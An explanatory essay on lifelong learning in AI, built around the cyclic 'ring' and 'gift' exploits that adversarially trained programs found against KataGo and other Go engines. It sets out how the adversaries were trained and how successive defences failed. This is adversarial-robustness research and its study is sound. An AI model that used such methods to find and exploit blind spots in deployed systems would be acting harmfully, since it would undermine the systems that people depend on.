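# Lifelong learning in AI: why trained systems do not adapt to new exploits, and whether any architecture can

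## Frozen models, self-play and what lifelong learning means

Lifelong learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its release without losing the abilities it already had. Researchers mostly call it "continual learning". Most AI systems have little of it, because developers stop training them before release, so they don't learn from the mistakes they make afterward.

Game-playing programs clearly show the drawback of frozen models. In February 2023, the forum that carried the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was discussing how a human amateur had beaten a top Go program with an exploit, a repeatable way to beat an otherwise much stronger system. Another program, the adversary, had found the exploit by training against its victim. A human professional would probably lose to such a trick only once or twice, but the Go program kept losing to it. One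 commenter attributed this to AI's lack of "efficient lifelong learning" and said that nobody can clearly see how to get there from current architectures. Whether that was right, and whether it is still right in late 2026, depends a good deal on what "efficient lifelong learning" means.

### Weights, training and the freeze

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a Go position or a passage of text, into an output, such as a move or the next word. To train it, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. They compute how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent, and a large network may need hundreds of thousands of these steps. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and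 the model is described as frozen.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes today's language models as being trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Developers gather feedback and release new versions, but that training happens separately, between releases. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this is a good thing for now, because malicious users could otherwise easily teach a model racism.

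Freezing a model after training is a practice older than chatbots. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls it "train-then-fix" and traces it through the history of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, had fixed weights when it competed, and so did AlphaGo when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The paper also describes an exception, Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers retrain it on users' reactions and release a new version about every two hours. As a result, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of them. So freezing is a choice, though Cursor has an unusually convenient signal to learn from, because each user accepts or ignores each suggestion within seconds.

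### Self-play and search

Top Go programs learn by playing against themselves, a method called self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns this way, starting from random play and given only the rules. Its network takes a position and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result.

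Before each move a tree search explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time. KataGo, the open-source Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced, decides which move $c$ to explore next by picking the largest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions already explored below move $c$, $P(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried. Programmers measure search effort in visits, the number of positions the program examines before it moves, and more visits make its play stronger.

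The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick unaided, so its choices can serve as the network's lessons. Once a game has ended with result $z$ (a win counts as $+1$, a loss as $-1$), gradient descent lowers the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the move probabilities that came out of the search and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result and the middle term pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. (The last one just keeps the weights small.) The improved network then plays the next games.

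Self-play training takes a lot of games. KataGo's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, from which Wu drew about 241 million training samples. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,150 years to play that many games. The run was still efficient, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation behind an earlier program of similar strength.

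During a match against an outside opponent, the program runs its search but does not update its weights, so the next game starts from the same network. The search can look like learning because it works out something about the current position, but the search tree affects only the moves of that game.

### Why nobody simply leaves training on

Neural networks respond badly to the obvious remedy, which is to keep running gradient descent and train on every lost game. An example with two weights shows why.

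Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The correct output is 2 for the input $(1,1)$ in task A, and 3 for the input $(1,0)$ in task B. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on A brings them to $(1,1)$, which gives the correct answer for A. If the model then trains on B alone with squared error, the loss is $(w_1-3)^2$, because $x_2$ is zero. The loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so $w_2$ stays at 1. With a step size of a quarter, $w_1$ goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and converges to 3. The model now answers B correctly, but its answer for A has changed from 2 to 4.

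| Weights | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, after training on A | 2 | 1 |
| $(3,1)$, after training on B alone | 4 | 3 |
| $(3,-1)$, never reached | 2 | 3 |

The last row is the important one. A pair of weights that satisfies both tasks exists, so the model had enough capacity. Gradient descent missed that pair because A had dropped out of the loss and nothing pulled towards it. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the general rule for models of this kind. When a new task leaves many solutions open, gradient descent ends at the one nearest to the old weights. For a single example with input $x$ and target $y$, that is

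$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{y - x^{\top}w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

The point $(3,1)$ is 2 away from $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ is about 2.83 away, so the smallest change that repairs B also breaks A.

The damage from the new task depends on the angle between the two tasks' inputs. If B's input had been $(1,-1)$, at right angles to A's, training on B would have left the model's answer on A unchanged. Evron and colleagues found that, after one pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when the inputs are neither perpendicular nor nearly aligned. The two inputs here are 45 degrees apart. Returning to old tasks reduces forgetting. If the toy model keeps alternating between A and B, its error on A after each round of training on B is 2, then 1, then 0.5, and keeps halving. Evron and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, forgetting always shrinks towards zero when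 a fixed set of tasks keeps repeating, but that some sequences that never repeat leave forgetting as bad as it can be.

Replay means mixing old examples into new training. KataGo's training includes a limited form of it, since each step draws on a window of recent games that grew to about 22 million samples.

In a network with millions of weights, the same effect is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) describe experiments from 1989 and 1990 in which even a little training on new data wiped out much of what small networks had learned, far more than people forget in comparable conditions, hence "catastrophic". Researchers in the 1980s had expected the effect to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect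 on older tasks. Training on both sets of data together lets the same network learn both, as in the toy example.

Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but anything that preserves old knowledge tends to interfere with learning new knowledge, a trade-off researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. How severe it is for today's large models remains an open question. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the record of an October 2025 seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues concluded that size and broad initial training fundamentally alter the trade-off, and that researchers still need to find out when size alone is enough to limit forgetting.

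### What lifelong learning requires

A system could forget nothing and still be a poor lifelong learner. One requirement is that experience leaves a change that outlasts the session. Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a user's preferences from the text in its current input without any change to its weights, but those preferences are lost if the next conversation begins blank. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, an essay on systems built around large language models, treats persistence as more or less a yes-or-no matter. How well a system learns and how much it forgets are matters of degree.

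*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) offers a strict test of retention, in which behaviour that was reliable before an update must still succeed afterwards on the same input and under the same conditions. The system must also stay able to learn, which is a separate requirement. Long training on one task after another can leave a network worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity.

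Sample efficiency, or how much a system improves per example or attempt, also matters. A Go program that needed a hundred thousand defeats to fix a weakness would be learning from experience in some sense, but opponents could exploit it for a long time. van de Ven and colleagues want a learner to adapt quickly without extensive retraining, use what it learns in one area to help in related ones, and cope without being told which task it faces. The last requirement applies to Go because a program isn't told when its opponent is adversarial.

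Revision is the requirement that gets the least attention. Martin Mundt argued at the 2025 seminar that it is often unrealistic to picture a learner as only adding to what it knows, as much of the field does, because some knowledge goes out of date and some was never right. One of his examples was a collection of books spanning 250 years. Language and society changed so much over that period that a model trained on the books in chronological order would have to give up some of what it had learned earlier. Revision conflicts with retention. A program that misjudges a certain kind of Go position needs to lose that judgement, and a method that protected all its old behaviour would protect the error too. The *Harness Continual Learning* definition avoids the worst of this conflict by protecting only what used to work.

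### Why the word "efficient" matters

Without it, the 2023 claim would be false, because developers can always adapt a system by training a new one from scratch on the old and new data together. Van de Ven and colleagues say companies tend to do this despite the cost, and Kanan and colleagues call the practice unsustainable for large models. The claim must therefore mean that nobody knows how to get the same result from a few experiences at modest expense.

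Learning from few examples and learning with little computation are separate goals. At the seminar Christopher Kanan argued that researchers should stop trying to minimise forgetting and instead maximise retained competence, and help with future tasks, per unit of computation, because data is plentiful and computing power is scarce. That seems right for a company keeping a language model up to date. It fits a newly discovered exploit less well, because examples are scarce: the first few defeats are the only evidence, and each further defeat does more harm. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures efficient learning from experience separately, alongside retention, transfer to other tasks and adaptation to change.

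Whether a system needs to learn after release depends on the problem. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines its subject as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning". Behdin and colleagues give checkers as a case outside this definition, because a program has provably solved the game and further learning can't raise its win rate. Go also has fixed rules, so a perfect frozen Go player is possible in principle and would have no exploits to repair. But nobody has solved Go on the full board, and existing programs only approximate perfect play. When an opponent looks for situations where that approximation fails, the program needs to keep learning even though the rules stay the same.

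### Whether the weights have to change

Researchers disagree about what lifelong learning means, partly because they have different purposes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for systems whose weights change, so a chatbot that looks up a stored note about a user doesn't count. This distinction makes sense for safety testing, which is the initiative's concern, because someone can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

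Others draw the boundary more widely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning from experience in professional work, writes the whole process as one update:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The weights are $\theta$, the new experience is $e$, and $s$ is what the system keeps outside its weights, such as notes, past cases or saved procedures. The software around the model (the "harness") later puts the relevant parts of this external memory into the model's input. A frozen model can still learn under this definition, because $s$ can change while $\theta$ stays fixed. Test-time training, which adjusts some weights by gradient steps while the model is in use, also counts, but only if the adjustments persist into later work. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* also counts learning within a very long input, though as a weaker form than a lasting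 change to the weights.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that a system can deal with the stability-plasticity dilemma without continuous weight updates. Updating a large model's weights takes a lot of compute and risks catastrophic forgetting, and bad updates can't be reliably undone. Written memory avoids some of these problems, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running systems that adapt mostly by retrieving stored material, finds the same trade-off between stability and plasticity in external memory. Stored notes can mislead even if they are never overwritten. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) observes that a learner with a memory still has to work out which past experience to retrieve and whether new information conflicts with what it already holds.

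The wider definition is more useful for asking whether a system stops falling for an exploit, because where the remedy is stored doesn't affect whether the exploit works again. The choice of definition makes no difference for the Go programs. In the design Wu describes, KataGo has no $s$ that carries anything from one match to the next, so a lost game can have a lasting effect only by changing the weights.

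## The Go exploit and the attempts to train it away

KataGo's weights have changed considerably since 2022, partly because its developer, David Wu, has been training it against the exploit. An outside group has tried two further repairs, a more intensive version of the same training and a different kind of network. After each repair, a newly trained adversary still won a large share of its games, usually with a variant of the same attack.

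### How a ring of stones gets lost

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. Much of the skill is judging early which groups will survive. Players often leave a doomed group on the board because the moves needed to capture it are worth more elsewhere.

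The attack exploits a mistake in that judgement. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. The victim surrounds it with stones that form a ring. Then the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, and the ring's liberties begin to run out. The victim can usually still escape at this stage, most simply by capturing the small group inside. But it rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary captures every stone in it, which decides the game. Researchers call this the cyclic attack.

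*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) follows one such game move by move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary placed the bait at move 20, then began an encirclement at move 74 that took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

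### How the adversary found it

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed victim, a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. The adversary began with random weights and learned much as KataGo does, except that it played the victim instead of itself and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat the victim rather than imitate it. Its search also differed from KataGo's in using the victim's network to choose the victim's moves. An attacker therefore needs to be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

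An adversary that began by playing at random would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first exploit found this way relied on the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. The adversary learned to set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind on the score. The adversary won 99.9% of games after about 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day here is the work of one Nvidia V100 graphics processor for a day). Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary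 learned the cyclic attack, which is the best-known exploit in Go.

The adversary's attack developed in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by luring KataGo into forming large groups with few liberties, but only some of these were rings, and a moderate amount of search was enough to defeat the attack. Rings became its main method at around 270 million steps. It began to set traps that closed slowly enough to beat a victim using a lot of search only towards 500 million steps. The whole run used 2,223 GPU-days, which was 14% of the compute used to train the victim by Wang and colleagues' estimate and 10% by a later one.

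### How strong the attack was

KataGo plays far better than any human at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search lowered the adversary's win rate slowly, to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, over 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and let it search longer. At 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from games against an adversary that had trained against victims with little search. The fully trained adversary set its traps earlier, an average of 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that this adversary had won against a victim with a million visits, KataGo still chose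 a losing move after a billion visits. More search reduces the weakness, but no practical amount would remove it.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Almost any amateur can beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so its wins can only come from a specific fault in KataGo.

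Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, produced better evidence. He studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He then gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also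 beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs, including FineArt, which is closed-source. A person can therefore learn the method on an open program and use it on one they can't inspect.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, about one in 1,250, from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. When one side's ring is captured in such a game, the result contradicts the network's confident estimate, and gradient descent corrects the estimate. Wu added more positions as online players found new kinds of ring, and the share of games starting from them grew to a few tenths of a percent.

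The training worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 of its test games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, and the repair was narrow. After Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

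In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) attacked later KataGo networks. The December 2023 network had received about three times as much of the new training as the May network. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 91% of games at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the training had blocked most other variants. Appendices in the longer version (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) give the training costs and describe the individual attacks.

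They also trained a second adversary to look for a new attack, starting from an early stage of the original one, before it had settled on rings. It found the "gift attack", in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones for nothing. Normally KataGo would take one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead then comes back to life. The blunder is strange because KataGo trained under that rule, its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids, and the gift wouldn't have helped it even without the rule. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's. It was much less effective above about 1,000 visits, where the cyclic attacks kept working.

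In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The network needed less training to block this cyclic adversary than it had needed for the first one.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. The adversary learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped the run to save money while the win rate was still rising.

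KataGo probably did not get worse between December and May, even though the win rate against it rose from 27% to 56%. The later adversary also beat the December network more often than the adversary trained against that network did, winning 35% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier run had got stuck on a narrow kind of ring. A win rate measures how well one attacker did, so it sets only a minimum for how exploitable the program is, and a low figure can just mean that the attacker was unlucky.

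Pelrine also tried the new attacks by hand, all against the December network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrow ring at 512 visits, but only three with the big ring at 4,096. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method required someone to find each new attack and record positions from it. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They took the 2022 network, which predated any of this training, and trained it against the original adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then froze the network and trained the adversary until it could win again or had used up its training budget. They alternated in this way for nine rounds. While the network was training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength.

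In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%, even against such weak play. It also kept beating all the earlier adversaries. Its training window was large enough to hold the games from every previous round, so it continued to train on the old attacks, a form of replay that the researchers hadn't planned. Catastrophic forgetting therefore doesn't explain why the defence eventually failed.

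It failed because the ninth adversary, trained against the final victim, found yet another ring, winning 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they differed in details such as where the ring lay and what was inside it. One used a very large inner group. Some staked out territory first and let the victim invade, so that the victim itself cut off the inner group, and the last favoured a tiny diamond of stones. These are all the same problem to a human player. Someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest, but the victim had to learn them more or less one at a time.

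The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. So repeated automated training against new adversaries and a year of training on hand-picked positions had left some of the same weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues worried that an adversary trained alongside the victim might not represent a real attacker, so they trained two more from outside the nine rounds. One of these, the "atari" adversary, started from the early version that didn't yet rely on rings, but still learned to attack them. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move, and surrounds a long ring held together by pairs of stones that are normally safe. Then it threatens to split one of the pairs. The victim should capture one of the stones in atari, but it protects the pair instead and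 loses the whole ring. The other new adversary begins its games by passing for several moves.

These two won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. This is the best result for any of the defences. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the network that the final victim started from. The result may not last, because adversaries don't improve steadily. The original one made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

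The defence weakened the victim's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, though it was still far stronger than any human. Across the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to stop a known attack takes little computing, but each attack has to be found first, and the computing this required limited the experiment to nine rounds.

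### Changing the network

Every program known to lose to the attack probably used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. A ring can stretch across a large part of the board, so this design was a plausible cause of the weakness, as Wu had suggested. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a program built around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play, and its training took 563 GPU-days.

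The result was far weaker than KataGo. The researchers estimated that it needed 65,536 visits per move to play about as well as KataGo's December 2023 network did with 64. They estimated that it still matched the top human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536, it reached ninth place on the public server and won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer-based program had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found this program the easiest of all to beat by hand. The weakness had appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to shrink as the program got stronger.

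The transformer had only 16 layers, which may have been too few to take in a whole ring. That should matter less on a smaller board, but the program still lost to the attack on 13-by-13 boards, and it badly misjudged a ring the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the program at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite concurrent work on ResTNet, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

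In one of the professional games, Ryan Li beat the transformer with a notoriously difficult opening sequence, the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed it too, until Wu added positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer never saw those positions and developed a similar weakness. So adding positions by hand can fix a blind spot in Go. It probably helped that the Flying Dagger is a particular sequence in a corner of the board, while rings come in countless shapes and sizes.

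### What the defences achieved

Tseng and colleagues compare each adversary's total training cost, including whatever it inherited from earlier adversaries, with the cost of training its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
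| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer took little compute to train and most of the adversary's compute was spent in earlier training. The adversary's additional training used less compute than training the transformer did.

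Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder and increased the computing they required. That is right for victims that search deeply, against which none of the new adversaries matched the original's record. Wang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that each point of win rate took more computing against a repaired network. But with less search, at 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games against the final victim of the nine rounds after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had reached that win rate against the undefended network.

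Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program makes losing blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid if given the position at the right moment. All of the defended programs did. An amateur can respond correctly to these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by declining to give away the two stones.

The published paper suggests two ways to improve this kind of training. One is to find attacks with much less compute, so that a program can train on far more of them. The other is to make the program learn more from each attack, which is what "efficient" means in "efficient lifelong learning". The Go results are fairly clear evidence that the programs lacked this efficiency. KataGo and the nine-round victim both trained on many kinds of ring, kept what they had learned, and still lost to the next kind. Every victim was also frozen while its adversary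 trained. Tseng and colleagues mention updating both together as another possible defence, but they did not test it.

Their experiments stop at the May 2024 network, the last and strongest of its size. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but testing them would have meant reworking the team's modified copy of the program. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed the exploits among the known imperfections of programs trained this way, citing earlier papers on the attacks. These results do not show how well KataGo's later networks, including the newer transformer ones, would hold up against an adversary trained to beat them. The vision transformer's losses are some reason to doubt that a new design would be enough without a change in how the program learns.

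## Why self-play leaves the weakness and a lost game does not repair it

Attackers can keep using rings against Go programs for three reasons. A program learns nothing while it is in use, so the same network that lost one game plays the next. Self-play, where the network did all its learning, rarely produces a large ring in danger of capture. When developers add such rings to the training games, the network learns to handle those rings but not other kinds. Continuing to train the network after release would address only the first reason, because rings would still be rare and the network would still need separate training on each kind.

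### What one lost game could teach

Even if KataGo's developers added every lost game to the training data, each one would have little weight. In the 2019 run that Wu described, each game supplied about 57 training samples and the network drew on a window of about 22 million, so one lost game would supply about one sample in every 380,000. Repeating the game thousands of times would give it more weight, but would also push the network towards memorising that one sequence of moves at the expense of everything else.

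The result of a game also gives little information about which moves were mistakes. Training pulls the network's estimate for every position towards the final result, so when KataGo loses a ring, the early positions, in which it was winning, get the same label as the fatal ones. In the game that Wang and colleagues followed move by move, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, but the result does not identify that move. Such errors average out over many games, because similar openings lead to wins elsewhere, but they cannot average out in a single game.

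Even with plenty of examples, learning spreads slowly from late positions to earlier ones. Wu described KataGo's early training against rings in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that RobertJasiek started. The newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions shortly before the capture, so an attacker who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win. Wu expected the learning to "propagate backward" over successive networks. Once a network evaluates the last few positions correctly, searches that start slightly earlier can reach those positions and produce better estimates for the next network to learn from.

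### How a network could miscount a ring

Wu's explanation of the misjudgement starts with how a convolutional network might count liberties. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network has to add up a group's liberties step by step along its stones. In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu compares the likely method to walking along the group in every direction and counting until the group ends.

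As a formula, and ignoring liberties that touch two stones, stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ the count

$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$ and the sum runs over its other neighbours in the group. In a line of stones, the counting starts at the two ends and arrives at the right total. A ring has no ends. If it has $L$ liberties in all, following the formula once around gives $m = m + L$, which has no solution, and the running count grows by $L$ with each lap. A ring with 6 liberties would count as 12 after two laps and 18 after three, so a group close to capture would look safe.

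A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. When the simple method miscounts, the group often survives anyway, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn the harder one. The network handles small rings correctly because they appear all the time and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

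Wu's evidence comes mostly from editing positions. KataGo's network predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so he could see the predicted fate of every group. The big error appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, but not when a group merely surrounded another or when he changed other features without changing the correct outcome. He found the same misjudgements in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. When RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box, Wu agreed that it was "definitely" not proven, and elsewhere put his confidence in the general picture above 70%.

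The vision transformer's losses weaken the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, since a transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers had also found no improvement from convolutional networks that took in larger patches of the board at once, although those networks learned from KataGo's old games instead of playing their own. Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play itself was a likely remaining cause. The transformer's losses are much weaker evidence against the other part of Wu's explanation, the rarity of large rings, because training on the same kind of games puts just as little pressure on a transformer to learn the harder count.

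### How rarely self-play produces a ring

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that self-play covers the possible positions by playing a very large number of games, with the search adding some exploration. This works well for situations that arise naturally. But to set the ring trap on purpose, one side would have to spend a hundred moves surrounding a group that its own network rates as safe. The opponent has the same network and the same blind spot. Neither side tries to set the trap, so dangerous rings appear only by accident. Wu guesses that they occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, and a notable case in professional play is rare enough to be reported in Go news.

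This problem isn't limited to Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites earlier findings that self-play from the opening position can give a program little training on important later positions, and that strong play does not imply perfect play. One remedy is to start some games from other positions, and *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes several ways to do this. KataGo starts some games after a few random moves, or from slightly altered positions from its past games. Another method, Go-Exploit, draws starting positions from a stored collection. But if the collection comes from the program's own games, it will also contain few rings, which is why Wu needed positions from outside.

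An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Let $n$ be the number of examples that the network needs for each kind of ring, $V$ the number of kinds that it has to learn separately, and $f$ the share of games that contain one. The number of games needed is

$$N = \frac{nV}{f}$$

The table assumes that $n$ is 10,000 and that self-play produces a dangerous ring once in 100,000 games. Nobody has measured either figure.

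| Share of games with a ring | Kinds to learn separately | Games needed | Compared with KataGo's 2019 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary self-play) | 1 | 1 billion | 240 times |
| 0.08% (Wu's first additions) | 1 | 12.5 million | 3 times |
| 0.08% | 1,000 | 12.5 billion | 3,000 times |
| 18% (as in the nine-round experiment) | 1,000 | 56 million | 13 times |

Starting 0.08% of games from ring positions makes the problem 80 times smaller, but covering a thousand kinds of position, with no generalisation between them, makes it a thousand times bigger again. The last row looks feasible, but it applies only if someone has already found all thousand kinds.

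KataGo's training fits the idea that rarity matters. Within about two months of adding ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of games, Wu saw the network's predictions for many of these positions change dramatically. He took this as a sign that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games.

### Why each ring needs its own lesson

Wu's account of the later attacks begins with the many kinds of ring. The ring can be large or small, and its stones solidly or loosely connected. It may contain a big eye, a small one or none (an eye is an empty space that a group encloses, and two make the group safe). The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. The ring may be racing an outside group to see which loses its liberties first, trying to make eyes, or both. Leaving size aside, these features allow 54 combinations. Wu also lists the number of liberties of each group, several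 complications involving repeated captures, and rings inside rings.

He therefore advises against reading much into the particular ring that an adversary uses. Once the adversary has found one that works, nothing in its training pushes it to look for others. So a developer who blocks that ring has learned very little about how many remain.

Ordinary capturing races are as varied as rings, and even professionals who have studied them for a lifetime misread some. But self-play explores these races reasonably well, and what the network learns from them carries over too little to rings. Tseng and colleagues similarly concluded from the nine-round experiment that the victims' internal representations did not seem to generalise smoothly from one ring to another.

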